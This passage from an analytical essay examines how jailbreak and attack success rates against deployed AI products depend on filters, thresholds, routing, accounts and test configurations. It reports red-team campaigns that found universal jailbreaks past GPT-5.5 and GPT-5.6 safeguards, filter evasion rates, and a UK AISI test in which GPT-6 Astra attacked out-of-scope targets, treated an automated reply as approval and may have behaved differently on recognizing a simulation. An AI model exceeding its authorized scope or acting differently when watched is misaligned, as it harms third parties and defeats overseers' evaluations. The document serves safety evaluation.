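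In Gringras's data, the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Scaffolds may matter more in other settings. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. In that study, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

Giving a model tools changes both how often attacks succeed and what a successful attack can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak of a chatbot without tools may produce text that violates a policy, while the same jailbreak of a connected agent can become a command to read, write, send or execute something. Tools also give attackers new ways in, such as instructions hidden in a document that the agent opens. The measured rate may still fall if testers count only completed actions, because an agent can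 agree to a harmful task and then fail at it. An agent that completes harmful actions in 10% of tests therefore isn't necessarily safer than a chatbot that produces harmful text in 20%.

### Filters and thresholds

Adding a filter that only blocks can't raise the success rate of a fixed set of attacks, but how much it lowers that rate depends heavily on the filter. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how often ten published jailbreaking methods beat a model on its own and how often they got past various filters. The tests used 417 harmful prompts and, to check for false alarms, 417 harmless prompts on matching topics.

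The AutoDAN attack succeeded on 98% of harmful prompts against Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. OpenAI's moderation filter, checking both the input and the output, let through 37% of the attacks, Meta's Llama Guard let through 13%, and InjecGuard let through 57%. A tester who reported only that the model was attacked "with a filter" would leave out which filter was used, even though the success rate depended heavily on it.

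The best filter for one attack may be useless against another. When Xin and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B, the filter GradSafe missed 3% of the attacks made with a method called AdvPrompter and 98% of those made with another method, ReNeLLM.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every jailbreaking method they tried can be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have overestimated the practical success of jailbreaks. The second conclusion seems right for tests that ignored filters. The first is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker has to beat only the filters that a product runs. Xin and colleagues also note that jailbreaking methods typically target the model's own training and don't account for filters. An attack designed with filters in mind would probably do better.

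The threshold is the score above which a filter blocks something. Lowering it blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. If a product receives a million harmless requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them would turn away 10,000. The company might well raise the threshold to avoid this, which would let more attacks through. A filter's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without its false alarm rate, and a result at one threshold doesn't carry over to another.

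### Accounts and routing

Independent measurements are harder to find for the parts of a system that depend on who is asking. It is usually clear whether these parts raise or lower the success rate, but not by how much.

OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model and get different answers. If hundreds of hostile prompts get a red team's account flagged during a test, the model may treat later attacks more strictly than earlier ones, and the success rate will depend partly on the order of the attacks. Testers can avoid this problem by using an account exempt from flagging, but they then measure a system that no ordinary attacker would face.

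Vetted access has the opposite effect, because it is meant to allow requests that the public version blocks. It also changes what should count as a success. Detailed help with finding a software vulnerability might be a safeguard failure on a free account but the intended service for a vetted security company. To measure the effect of the account tier, testers could send the same attacks from an ordinary, a flagged and a vetted account and apply one success criterion to all three.

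Rerouting turns the measured rate into an average over two models. If a share w of the attacks goes to a fallback model, then

measured rate = (1 − w) × rate on the main model + w × rate on the fallback model.

Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on the main model and 40% of the time on an older fallback, and the system reroutes 30% of attacks to the fallback. The measured success rate is 19%, which is not the rate for either model but may still be the right figure for the product. A harmful answer from a weaker model may be less useful to an attacker, so rerouting could reduce the harm even though it raises the success rate. A fallback that refuses more readily than the main model would lower both the success rate and the harm.

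Account enforcement mainly affects persistent attackers. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A ban after 20 attempts would cut that to 18%. The ban does nothing about an attack that works the first time, and it helps much less if the attacker can easily open another account. OpenAI says that its enforcement thresholds and practices vary by product surface, so the results of even a careful test of enforcement in ChatGPT might not apply to the API.

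### Why layers need a joint test

A model-level result measures what the model does on its own, while a system-level result measures what reaches the user after all safeguards are applied. One system card may contain both. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the main model without the classifiers it uses in production, and says these tests measure one layer of its defences. It tested the standards for users under 18 with the protections for that group in place. Comparing results from the two sets of tests would mix two configurations.

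Attacks that beat a model can still fail against the deployed product. In tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, experts beat the model, but the classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. The experts used prompts and grading rubrics that OpenAI or outside experts had written to probe the boundary of OpenAI's policy on severe biological assistance. OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked the verified high-severity jailbreaks.

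OpenAI gives no counts for this campaign, so readers can't calculate a success rate for either the model or the system. They also can't tell how well the classifier performed on failures outside the high-priority group. Even counts for each layer wouldn't be enough to calculate the system's rate, as an invented example shows.

Suppose testers send 200 attacks to a model without its filter, and 60 succeed (30%). They then run the filter separately on the same 200 attacks, and 10 escape it (5%). Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that would get past both layers, 1.5% or 3 of the 200, only if attacks that succeed against the model are as likely to escape the filter as the rest.

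That calculation assumes that attacks that beat the model are as likely as the others to escape the filter. If all 10 attacks that escaped the filter failed against the model, no attack gets past both layers, and the combined rate is 0%. If all 10 are among the 60 that beat the model, the combined rate is 5%, more than three times the multiplied figure. The results of the two separate tests are consistent with either rate or anything in between.

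If two layers have separate rates a and b, the combined rate is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. AutoDAN's 98% success rate against Mistral 7B and 37% pass rate through OpenAI's filter imply a combined rate between 35% and 37%. The range is much wider for ReNeLLM, which beat Llama 3.1 8B on 56% of prompts and got 39% of its attacks through the same filter. Those two figures alone allow a combined rate anywhere from 0% to 39%, while multiplying them gives 22%.

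The combined rate is uncertain here because Xin and colleagues' pass rate counts every attack the filter didn't flag, including those the model refused. A refusal contains nothing harmful for an output filter to flag, so a filter's results on one model are also hard to apply to another. With a jailbreaking method called PAIR, OpenAI's filter flagged 78% of Mistral 7B's outputs but only 2% of Llama 2 7B's. This must be partly because PAIR succeeded on 94% of prompts against Mistral and 25% against Llama 2, so there was much less for the filter to find in Llama 2's outputs.

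In practice, the combined success rate could be lower or higher than the product of the two layers' separate rates. It could be lower because an elaborate disguise may confuse the model but also make the filter more likely to flag it. Xin and colleagues found some evidence of such a trade-off, since some advanced attacks evaded detection but achieved less overall. The combined rate could be higher because a convincing cover story might get past both layers, particularly if the filter is itself a language model trained on similar examples. Attackers who can see only whether they got a harmful answer will also keep the attacks that beat both layers and discard the others.

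Testers therefore need to run the attacks against the assembled system. If they also record what each layer did with each attack, the same test gives the model-level rate, the filter's detection rate and the overlap between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue more generally that separate defences rarely combine as well as their designers hope.

### Tests with the safeguards off

Testers sometimes switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do or how it behaves without them. UK AISI says that, as a trusted testing partner, it can disable developers' cyber classifiers to bring out a model's underlying capabilities.

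In September 2026, UK AISI published such a test of GPT-6 Astra, run before the model's public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the cyber classifiers were off and the test took place in a simulation. Astra was assigned a security test, but in 29.2% of runs it completed a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they depend on) against software outside the assigned scope. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. UK AISI then tried stricter instructions that limited the security test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

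The 29.2% measures how often Astra did something its operators had not authorized. It is not an attack success rate, because nobody was trying to get past Astra's safeguards. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A different reply might well have produced a different rate. UK AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have recognized the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

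A developer could fairly object that customers don't use the model this way. For that reason, the result shouldn't be presented as the rate for the public product, but it still shows how the model itself behaves under the tested conditions. OpenAI raised this objection to an earlier UK AISI evaluation, in which agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. A spokesperson said the tests ran "under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI also described disabling the classifiers as a way to measure underlying capability, and UK AISI agrees that the conditions were unlike public access.

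UK AISI notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but that doesn't mean the classifiers would have stopped every attempt. Finding out how often they succeed would take another test with the classifiers on.

In capability tests, the target's configuration can also affect the success rate. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network with strong defences in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and UK AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also gave the models a better starting position than intended. However, UK AISI thought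 that bigger budgets, better scaffolding or a human guide could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

Such results still matter for judging a safeguard because they help show how bad a failure would be. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time on a model able to break into a well-defended network could be more dangerous than one that works half the time on a model that can only describe the attempt.

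### One setup for all, or each product's own

Anyone ranking models also has to choose a setup for each one. A common setup would use the same system prompt, sampling settings and tools for every model, with no filters. That suits a company deciding which model to build on, since it will add its own safeguards later. But a common setup may favour a model that happens to work well with the chosen prompt or scaffold, as the opposite effects of map-reduce on Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 suggest. It may also be impossible, because an outside tester usually can't remove the filters from a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's service.

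Testing each product in its own configuration is better for estimating what an attacker could get from it today. Testers keep the threat model and the success criterion the same but let the safeguards differ, because the safeguards are part of what they are comparing. The resulting ranking is little evidence about the models themselves, since a weakly trained model behind a good filter could rank above a well-trained model with no filter.

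Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report results that fit either design. They work at Scale AI, which does red teaming for AI developers and other clients. In September 2026 Scale sent 1,849 human-written prompts to six models. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting the model to cooperate. A language model judged a response to be a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

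With this many prompts, chance could explain only a few points of the gap between 44% and 16%. The setup could explain more. Alongside these figures, Oathout and colleagues describe the prompts and the judge but not the system prompts, the filters or how Scale accessed each model. If Scale used the developers' own services for the closed models and ran the open-weight model without a filter, the results compare some models with filters to one without. A closed model that would fail on 30% of the prompts without a filter would score 10% with a filter that caught two thirds of those failures. Artificial Analysis made the equivalent choice for its safety index and disclosed it, so readers can account for it when interpreting the scores.

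Even then, the comparison would be fair for an attacker choosing between products, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a filter. Oathout and colleagues use the result to argue that attackers refused by a frontier model will turn to a more permissive one. To tell whether closed developers train their models to refuse more reliably, a reader would need to know what else stood between the prompts and the models.

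The 44% is also the rate for the highest-scoring model, not an average for open-weight models. Each prompt was a single message with no follow-up, but Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models the way attackers use them, as agents that write and run code. Testing that way could change all six rates and their order.

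## From the tested setup to the deployed one

Testers often can't attack a product exactly as the public uses it, so people argue from the configuration that the testers attacked to the one that users reach. The commonest argument runs as follows:

1. The testers attacked the system without one of its layers, such as an output filter, and achieved 47% of their goals.
2. The deployed system has that layer.
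3. Adding a layer can't raise the success rate.
4. Attackers therefore achieve at most 47% of their goals against the deployed system.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) contains a version of this argument. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the three GPT-5.6 models without the classifiers it uses in production, and it expects those classifiers to make jailbreaking much harder.

The argument holds for a fixed set of attacks. If the layer doesn't make any attack more likely to succeed, it can't raise the average success rate. The rate tested without the layer is then an upper bound on the rate the same attacks would achieve with it.

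However, the conclusion is about a deployed product and its real attackers, so it depends on three more conditions. The test and the deployment must differ only in the layer missing from the test, that layer must do nothing except block, and the testers must have searched for attacks as hard as real attackers would.

### What the ceiling depends on

Deployed products often differ from tested ones in more than one layer. In August 2026, OpenAI added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model, failed on about 0.05% of the attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly through chat. When the malicious instructions were in content that the model processed as an agent, the average attack success rate was 3.77%.

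The two sets of attacks differed, so tools alone may not explain the gap. Still, using the chat figure as an upper limit for an agent that reads outside content would have understated the agent's rate by a factor of about 75. An additional filter would have to stop nearly 99% of the indirect attacks to bring the rate down to 0.05%.

Developers also apply test results from one of their products to another. OpenAI usually relies on its safety tests of GPT-5.5 to judge GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model using more parallel computing power for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing power could matter. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it depends on OpenAI knowing in advance which differences matter.

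Testers can also be wrong about their own setup. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, ran cyber evaluations that it intended to isolate from the internet. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during these tests.

For ordinary use, a developer can check how well its tests predict production. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, has a model write a new final answer, and grades it. When OpenAI compared results from this method with GPT-5.5's behavior in production, the median error across categories was a factor of 1.2, which is good for such rare events. However, because OpenAI had changed its method since publishing the GPT-5.5 card, it couldn't fairly check the card's forecasts, including the expectation that production rates would be lower. Developers also can't learn much about attackers from a sample of ordinary conversations,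 because attackers are few and unusual.

A safeguard layer may do more than block content, depending on the system around it. In GPT-5.6 Sol and the mid-sized GPT-5.6 Terra, classifiers monitor patterns in the model's internal activations while it writes an answer. If the patterns look dangerous, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then either blocks the rest or resumes. For a given answer, this can only reduce what the user receives.

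But OpenAI also lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a prompt on a less capable model, because the stricter safeguards inconvenience harmless users. An attack that Sol would have refused might trigger the filter and then succeed when the attacker retries it on the less capable model. The filter and the retry option together could therefore raise the success rate, as rerouting can, unless the attacker could have chosen that model from the start. In that case, the retry option only saves the attacker effort.

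A developer with a good filter might also reasonably train the model behind it to refuse less often, and the deployed model would then differ from the one that testers attacked without the filter. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests about advanced biology, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, while its failures on severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. OpenAI doesn't attribute either change to its filters, and it trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail together. Still, the figures show that a model's own refusals can weaken slightly between releases while the developer adds other safeguards.

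The assumption that attackers put in no more effort than testers is probably the hardest to defend. Testers might achieve 47 of 100 goals in a week on a system without its filter, while attackers with a year might achieve 80 on the same system. If the filter stops a quarter of those 80 successes, attackers still achieve 60 goals. The deployed rate is then above the supposed ceiling of 47%, even though the filter helped and nothing else about the system changed. Similarly, a ceiling on the success rate for single attempts doesn't apply to an attacker who makes 100 attempts.

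The tested success rate is an upper limit for all attackers only if the testers found a working attack for every goal that has one. Few red teams would claim that, but they can usually claim an upper limit for attackers who use the same techniques with the same effort. Chance makes even that limit slightly uncertain, since 47 successes in 100 independent trials are compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 57%.

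### A ceiling is not an estimate

Even where all the assumptions hold, "at most 47%" means the deployed rate could be 46%, 5% or zero. The bound doesn't justify quoting 47% as the deployed rate, as critics tend to do, or assuming that the rate must be close to zero, as developers often do in reply.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 give an attack's success rate both with and without the blocking layers. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It then applied the best one to CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks on which a model may need hundreds of tool calls, and counted the tasks the attacker could complete.

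With blocking switched off, the jailbroken Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. In OpenAI's first internal campaign against the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after further mitigations it succeeded on none. The 83.0% figure was a valid upper bound on the deployed success rate in both cases, but it would have been far too high as an estimate of that rate.

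Long tasks probably explain part of the drop from 83% to 10%. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so an attack has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. Even if a filter missed 95% of harmful turns, a 50-turn task would have only about an 8% chance of finishing without a block, assuming each miss were independent. This protection depends on the attacker being unable to resume after a block, and it doesn't apply where a single answer is enough to cause harm.

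A filter's miss rate from a separate test doesn't turn the ceiling into an estimate either. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 80.6% of the examples in a cybersecurity test set and 94.8% in a biology set. OpenAI built both sets from borderline and high-risk cases in real traffic, cases from its investigators, and synthetic examples. The cybersecurity examples aren't a random sample of successful jailbreaks, so the system's 19.4% miss rate on them may not hold for those jailbreaks.

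A ceiling is most useful when it is low. If a company can tolerate a 1% attack success rate and the model alone fails on 0.3% of a demanding and representative set of attacks, the company may not need to know how much the filter adds. A ceiling of 47% would not show whether the whole system stays within that 1% limit, so the company would have to test the whole system.

### Tests of a stronger or a different system

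Sometimes the tested system has more protection than the deployed one. A developer might test with every filter on and a cautious system prompt, then sell API access to customers who write their own prompts. If the deployed system differs only in lacking a layer that does nothing but block, the tested rate is a floor on the deployed rate for the same attacks, just as a critic's high rate against a less protected system is a ceiling. If a red team succeeds 2% of the time against the protected version, the deployed rate is at least about 2% and could be much higher.

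Safeguards differ even within the GPT-5.6 release. Luna, the smallest model, doesn't have the activation classifiers that protect Sol and Terra. Vetted customers can get help that the public version blocks, though OpenAI says it still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk categories. A red-team success rate from the public version of Sol can't be taken as a lower bound for Luna, because the underlying models differ as well as the safeguards.

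The tested setup often has weaker safeguards than the deployed one in one respect and stronger safeguards in another. For example, the testers may have had no filter to get past but faced a strict system prompt that most customers don't use. Adding the filter might lower the success rate by 20 points and removing the prompt might raise it by 30, or the sizes might be reversed. Unless at least one of the two effects has been measured, the tested rate can't be treated as an upper or lower bound on the deployed rate.

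Testers can also have both advantages and disadvantages compared with real attackers. Four private red-teaming organizations had over a month to attack GPT-5.6 before launch. OpenAI gave them an endpoint that mirrored the product, along with the safety monitor's written reasoning and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers wouldn't see that reasoning or feedback, and OpenAI says this access let the testers look for weak points far more systematically. But real attackers have as long as the product stays on the market, and there may be many more of them. It isn't clear which side's advantages matter more.

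A red-team success rate may rise or fall when a new model version replaces the one tested, even if the developer has improved its safeguards. On OpenAI's difficult cyber prompts from real traffic, the share of responses that broke its policy fell from 7.2% for GPT-5.5 to 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on severe biology requests the share rose. A new version is therefore a good reason to test again rather than assume that the rate has fallen.

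### "You did not test the recommended configuration"

A developer may reply that the tested setup isn't the one that matters because it advises customers to use a different one. This reply is strong if the developer published the advice before the test, made it specific enough to follow, and can show that most customers follow it, but weak if people run the default. Advice published after the test is a fix, and testers can hardly be faulted for not using it.

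Take a product that attackers beat 47% of the time in its default setup and 5% of the time with a recommended filter. If 90% of customers use the filter, the average rate over customers is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 47% = 9.2%.

If only 20% use it, the average is 38.6%. The developer's reply could be accurate in both cases, but in the second, the critic's 47% is much closer to the average across customers.

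Even a correct average over customers may be the wrong number to use, because attackers aren't spread evenly among them. Someone who wants a harmful answer can look for a product without the filter, so the relevant configuration for this kind of misuse is the weakest one the attacker can get. Who controls the setting matters most. If companies run the filter to protect their own agents against malicious web pages, the recommendation protects every company that follows it. But it doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who controls the setting, such as one running an open-weight model on their own computer.

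Account enforcement on OpenAI's API also depends partly on the customer's choices. A company that serves many people through one API account can attach a safety identifier to its traffic, which lets OpenAI trace suspicious behaviour to an individual user and act against that user alone. Without the identifier, OpenAI can't target its response as precisely and risks cutting off a harmless application. If testers attacked a product without identifiers, the result would apply to every product that doesn't use them, though OpenAI could fairly say that a better setup was available. A reader would want to know how many products don't use identifiers.

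Grok 4.1 Fast is a clearer case, because the reasoning mode that made Cisco's attacks less successful is off by default. If xAI answered a critical result by saying that the testers should have turned reasoning on, it would be pointing to a real improvement, but customers get that improvement only if they change the default.

The reply is strongest when testers removed a safeguard that every ordinary user faces. OpenAI, for example, objected that UK AISI had tested agents without cyber classifiers. But UK AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could find their own tools and work in conditions closer to a real attacker's. OpenAI's description of the setups as "reduced-safeguard configurations" is accurate, since the missing classifiers made them weaker than the public system, but it leaves out the internet access.

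If a developer replies that the recommended setup would have done better but gives no attack success rate for it, that claim is still a hypothesis. The developer can usually test it by running the testers' attacks on that setup, and can then publish the rate and invite the testers back.

### What a retest has to hold fixed

A retest of a disputed layer has to keep the same model snapshot, requests, system prompt, tools, number of attempts, judge and success criterion. If the testers switch to the recommended filter and a newer model at the same time, and the success rate then falls, they can't tell which change was responsible.

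*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) used this design on a different problem. Three AI agents with unequal resources each chose how much to contribute to a shared target, and a rule determined what happened to them if they fell short. Chen changed only the clause that stated the rule and kept the agents, the task and the rest of the prompt the same. Across 33,924 games with seven models, the choice of rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model.

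These games differ greatly from jailbreaks, but two of the results are relevant to retests. The safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro was not the safest for any of the other six models, so a fix that works on one model may fail on another. When Chen stopped naming the agent that would bear the loss, GPT-5.1's targeting of the poorest agent fell from 81% to 22% in a one-shot test. But over repeated rounds, the agents inferred the hidden rule from who had been eliminated, and the change only delayed the targeting. Similarly, a retest that allows fewer attempts than the original could make a safeguard look better.

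Testers should also rerun the old configuration alongside the new one, because the published figure for the same model can change. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card implies that the model gave disallowed answers to 2.1% of challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing. In the GPT-5.6 card, the figure for GPT-5.5 is 6.0%, although the figures for three older models are the same in both cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders, datasets and tested model snapshots change over time. A new model with a 4% rate would look less safe than GPT-5.5 by the first figure and safer by the second.

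OpenAI's forecasts for harassment show the same problem on a larger scale. The forecast rate fell sixfold, from 56 in every 100,000 conversation turns in the GPT-5.5 card to 8.6 for Sol in the GPT-5.6 card, but OpenAI had changed its method in between. When it applied the new method to both models, it found no significant change in harassment.

After changing a safeguard, a developer has two sensible ways to retest it. Replaying the original attacks shows whether the change stops those attacks. Giving a comparable team the same access and hours to look for new attacks shows whether the system has become harder to break. A developer can do well on the replay and badly on the new search, particularly if it built the fix from the replayed attacks.

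Either retest should also include harmless requests. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and admits that they hinder ordinary users. If customers respond by moving to a configuration with fewer checks, the retest will have measured a system they no longer use.

### Six hours against GPT-5.5

UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. It worked on all of OpenAI's malicious test queries, even when the model acted as an agent over many turns. These test results, which OpenAI published on April 23, 2026, do not establish how well the deployed safeguards work.

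The jailbreak, which took one skilled team six hours to find, is strong evidence that the tested version had a serious weakness. OpenAI reports the attack that worked but not the failures before it, so the result is not a 100% attack success rate in the usual sense. The time needed also depends on the attacker, since a less skilled one might need weeks or never succeed, while someone who obtained the finished jailbreak might need minutes.

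UK AISI's result describes the safeguards as they were before OpenAI updated them. The updates may well have helped, but knowing that OpenAI made them doesn't tell us how much.

The configuration issue stopped UK AISI from checking the final setup, so there was no independent finding, good or bad, about the final safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the issue in the deployed version, which would be more worrying because it would suggest a fault in the product the public was using. OpenAI says the fault was in the version provided to UK AISI, in which case it isn't evidence about the public product.

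By November 25, 2026, AISI's list of publications showed no later check of GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

OpenAI's most reassuring statement is that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external campaigns. That statement is based on separate tests, in which other red-teamers used prompts OpenAI had chosen to probe the boundary of its policy, including attempts to get past the classifier that reasons about safety.

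OpenAI's statement covers only verified, high-severity jailbreaks from these campaigns, and OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. It also doesn't report retrying UK AISI's jailbreak on the final configuration, which would have been the obvious check.

The larger limitation is that OpenAI used the campaigns to improve the safeguards. It compared successive configurations and confirmed that later ones resisted the strategies it had already seen. That result is useful, but showing resistance to new attacks required a new search against the final configuration. If UK AISI had spent 60 hours on that search without success, it would have been much better evidence than any number of blocked replays.

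### Jailbreaks in every round against GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.6, UK AISI and OpenAI searched for jailbreaks over several rounds, in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. UK AISI could read the exact wording of the policy and the safety monitor's reasoning, and it saw the classifiers' labels in real time.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round before the card's publication on July 9, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve its performance on public benchmarks of offensive cyber skill. Preserving performance matters because a jailbreak that gets past the safeguards but makes the model much less capable is of little use to an attacker.

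These rounds directly tested whether blocking known attacks protects against new ones. UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks as OpenAI improved the system in response to earlier findings. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected further red teaming to turn up similar ones. The drop from 10% to 0% for OpenAI's own automated jailbreak likewise applies only to that one attack.

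The improvements may have made jailbreaks harder to find, even though every round ended in one. OpenAI doesn't report how many hours UK AISI needed in each round. If the time rose from two hours to 20, for example, attackers would face a much harder job. OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

The most useful number for judging a deployed safeguard would be the effort a capable attacker needs with an ordinary account. UK AISI's extra access probably made its searches faster, but nobody has published by how much. To find out, testers could give one team the extra information and a similar team only the public product with account enforcement active, then compare how long each takes. Until someone does this, "within hours" is best read as the time experts need with inside information. We don't know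 whether outsiders would need about as long or much longer.

### What a security certificate covers

Buyers of firewalls, smart cards and other IT products have dealt with changing configurations for decades. Many rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent evaluators examine a product and a national authority issues a certificate. According to the CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate applies only to the versions and configurations specified in a document called the Security Target. If the product goes from version 1.0 to 1.0.1, the certificate does not cover the new version unless the developer takes further steps.

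*Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), sets out those steps. The CCDB maintains the rules that participating countries share. The document's definition of a changed product includes a new release, the same product with patches for known bugs, and the same version on a different hardware or software platform. By that standard, putting an already tested AI model into a new scaffold would also count as a change.

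After a change to a certified product, the developer analyses the effect on security, tests that the new code works as part of the product, and writes an impact analysis report. The authority that issued the certificate then decides whether the effect is minor or major. If it is minor, the product can go through maintenance, which extends the existing certificate to the new version and produces a public report of the changes. If it is major, evaluators must analyse and test the product again before the authority issues a new certificate, though they can reuse earlier evidence.

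CCDB says that maintenance provides no assurance against vulnerabilities or attack methods discovered since the original certificate was issued. That assurance requires a re-evaluation or a re-assessment. In a re-assessment, evaluators update the vulnerability analysis of an unchanged product and repeat penetration tests where necessary. A certified product can therefore need new tests because its code has changed or because attackers have improved.

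The 2021 rules have since been succeeded by a version dated February 2024. *Assurance Continuity* (2025), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, follows that version and still distinguishes maintenance from re-evaluation. IPA's *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, which describes the Japanese scheme, likewise reserves maintenance for changes with only a small impact on security, and uses re-assessment for an unchanged product when the attacks have changed.

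Under rules like these, OpenAI could not have decided on its own that UK AISI's findings applied to GPT-5.5's updated safeguards. It would have had to document each change and its effects, and someone else would have decided whether new testing was needed. OpenAI's evidence would have included the updated safeguards' success in blocking the old jailbreaks, but that wouldn't have counted as assurance against new ones.

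The Common Criteria would be hard to copy directly. AI developers may change a filter's threshold or a system prompt far more often than a certification body could review them, and small changes can greatly affect a model's behaviour. Each Common Criteria evaluation also has a stated level of vulnerability analysis, whereas red teams have no agreed scale for how hard they tried.

Certification doesn't solve the problem of the recommended configuration either. CCDB's rules allow certification to cover only some of a product's functions, so a customer can buy a certified product and run it in a way no evaluator examined. According to an ISO/IEC draft of the standard, an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the security properties and methods involved, and buyers should check whether that context fits their own situation.

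## What one successful attack shows

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can get its chatbot to help break into a company's network. A single genuine success is an existence proof that someone can, so it refutes the claim for the configuration the attacker used, even if a thousand other attempts failed.

Few developers of leading models claim that much. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks was probably impossible. One jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have contradicted that statement. It could still have refuted a narrower claim, such as that a bypass would give attackers nothing dangerous, but only once someone had examined what the attacker got.

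We also can't tell from a single success how often attacks succeed. A harmful answer posted online may have come from the first attempt or the ten-thousandth, and people rarely post their failures. Even if we know the number of attempts, one success gives only a rough estimate. Suppose an attacker stops at the first success, on attempt 200. The best single estimate is a 1 in 200 chance per attempt, but if the attempts were independent, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 54. That range applies only to this request and this way of attacking.

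### Checking a reported success

Someone has to verify a reported success before it counts against a deployed system. Replaying the attack can fail to reproduce a real success because a model's answers vary. If an attack works 5% of the time, 20 replays will all fail about 36% of the time, so a developer who sees only refusals hasn't shown that the report was false. The developer may also have changed the safeguards since the attack. A developer with logs can check what the model wrote without a replay. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and could presumably look up a recent exchange.

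It also matters which model answered and which safeguards were running. A product can send a request to a model the user did not choose, and a tester's account may have different filters from a public user's.

A person then has to read the answer, because in a large search an automated judge will often mark at least one failed attack as a success. Even when the model does not refuse, its answer may be wrong, incomplete or too vague to use.

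The last check is whether the answer gave the attacker more help than they could have got from tools such as a search engine, a textbook or another AI model. Security researchers call this extra help uplift. An answer with no uplift can still reveal a fault in the safeguard, and the same fault may let through a more harmful answer. But it isn't evidence that the product has made a real-world attack easier.

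### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak may unlock one behaviour or hundreds. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks a very specific behaviour and universal if it unlocks a wide range of harmful ones. Unlike FAR.AI, it doesn't set a numerical threshold.

A universal jailbreak supports a much broader conclusion than a narrow one, because its discoverer has tried it on many requests. The UK AISI jailbreak that worked on all of OpenAI's malicious cyber queries showed a general weakness in that version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. A jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer might not work on any other request. We can't infer from either kind how many attackers would find such a method.

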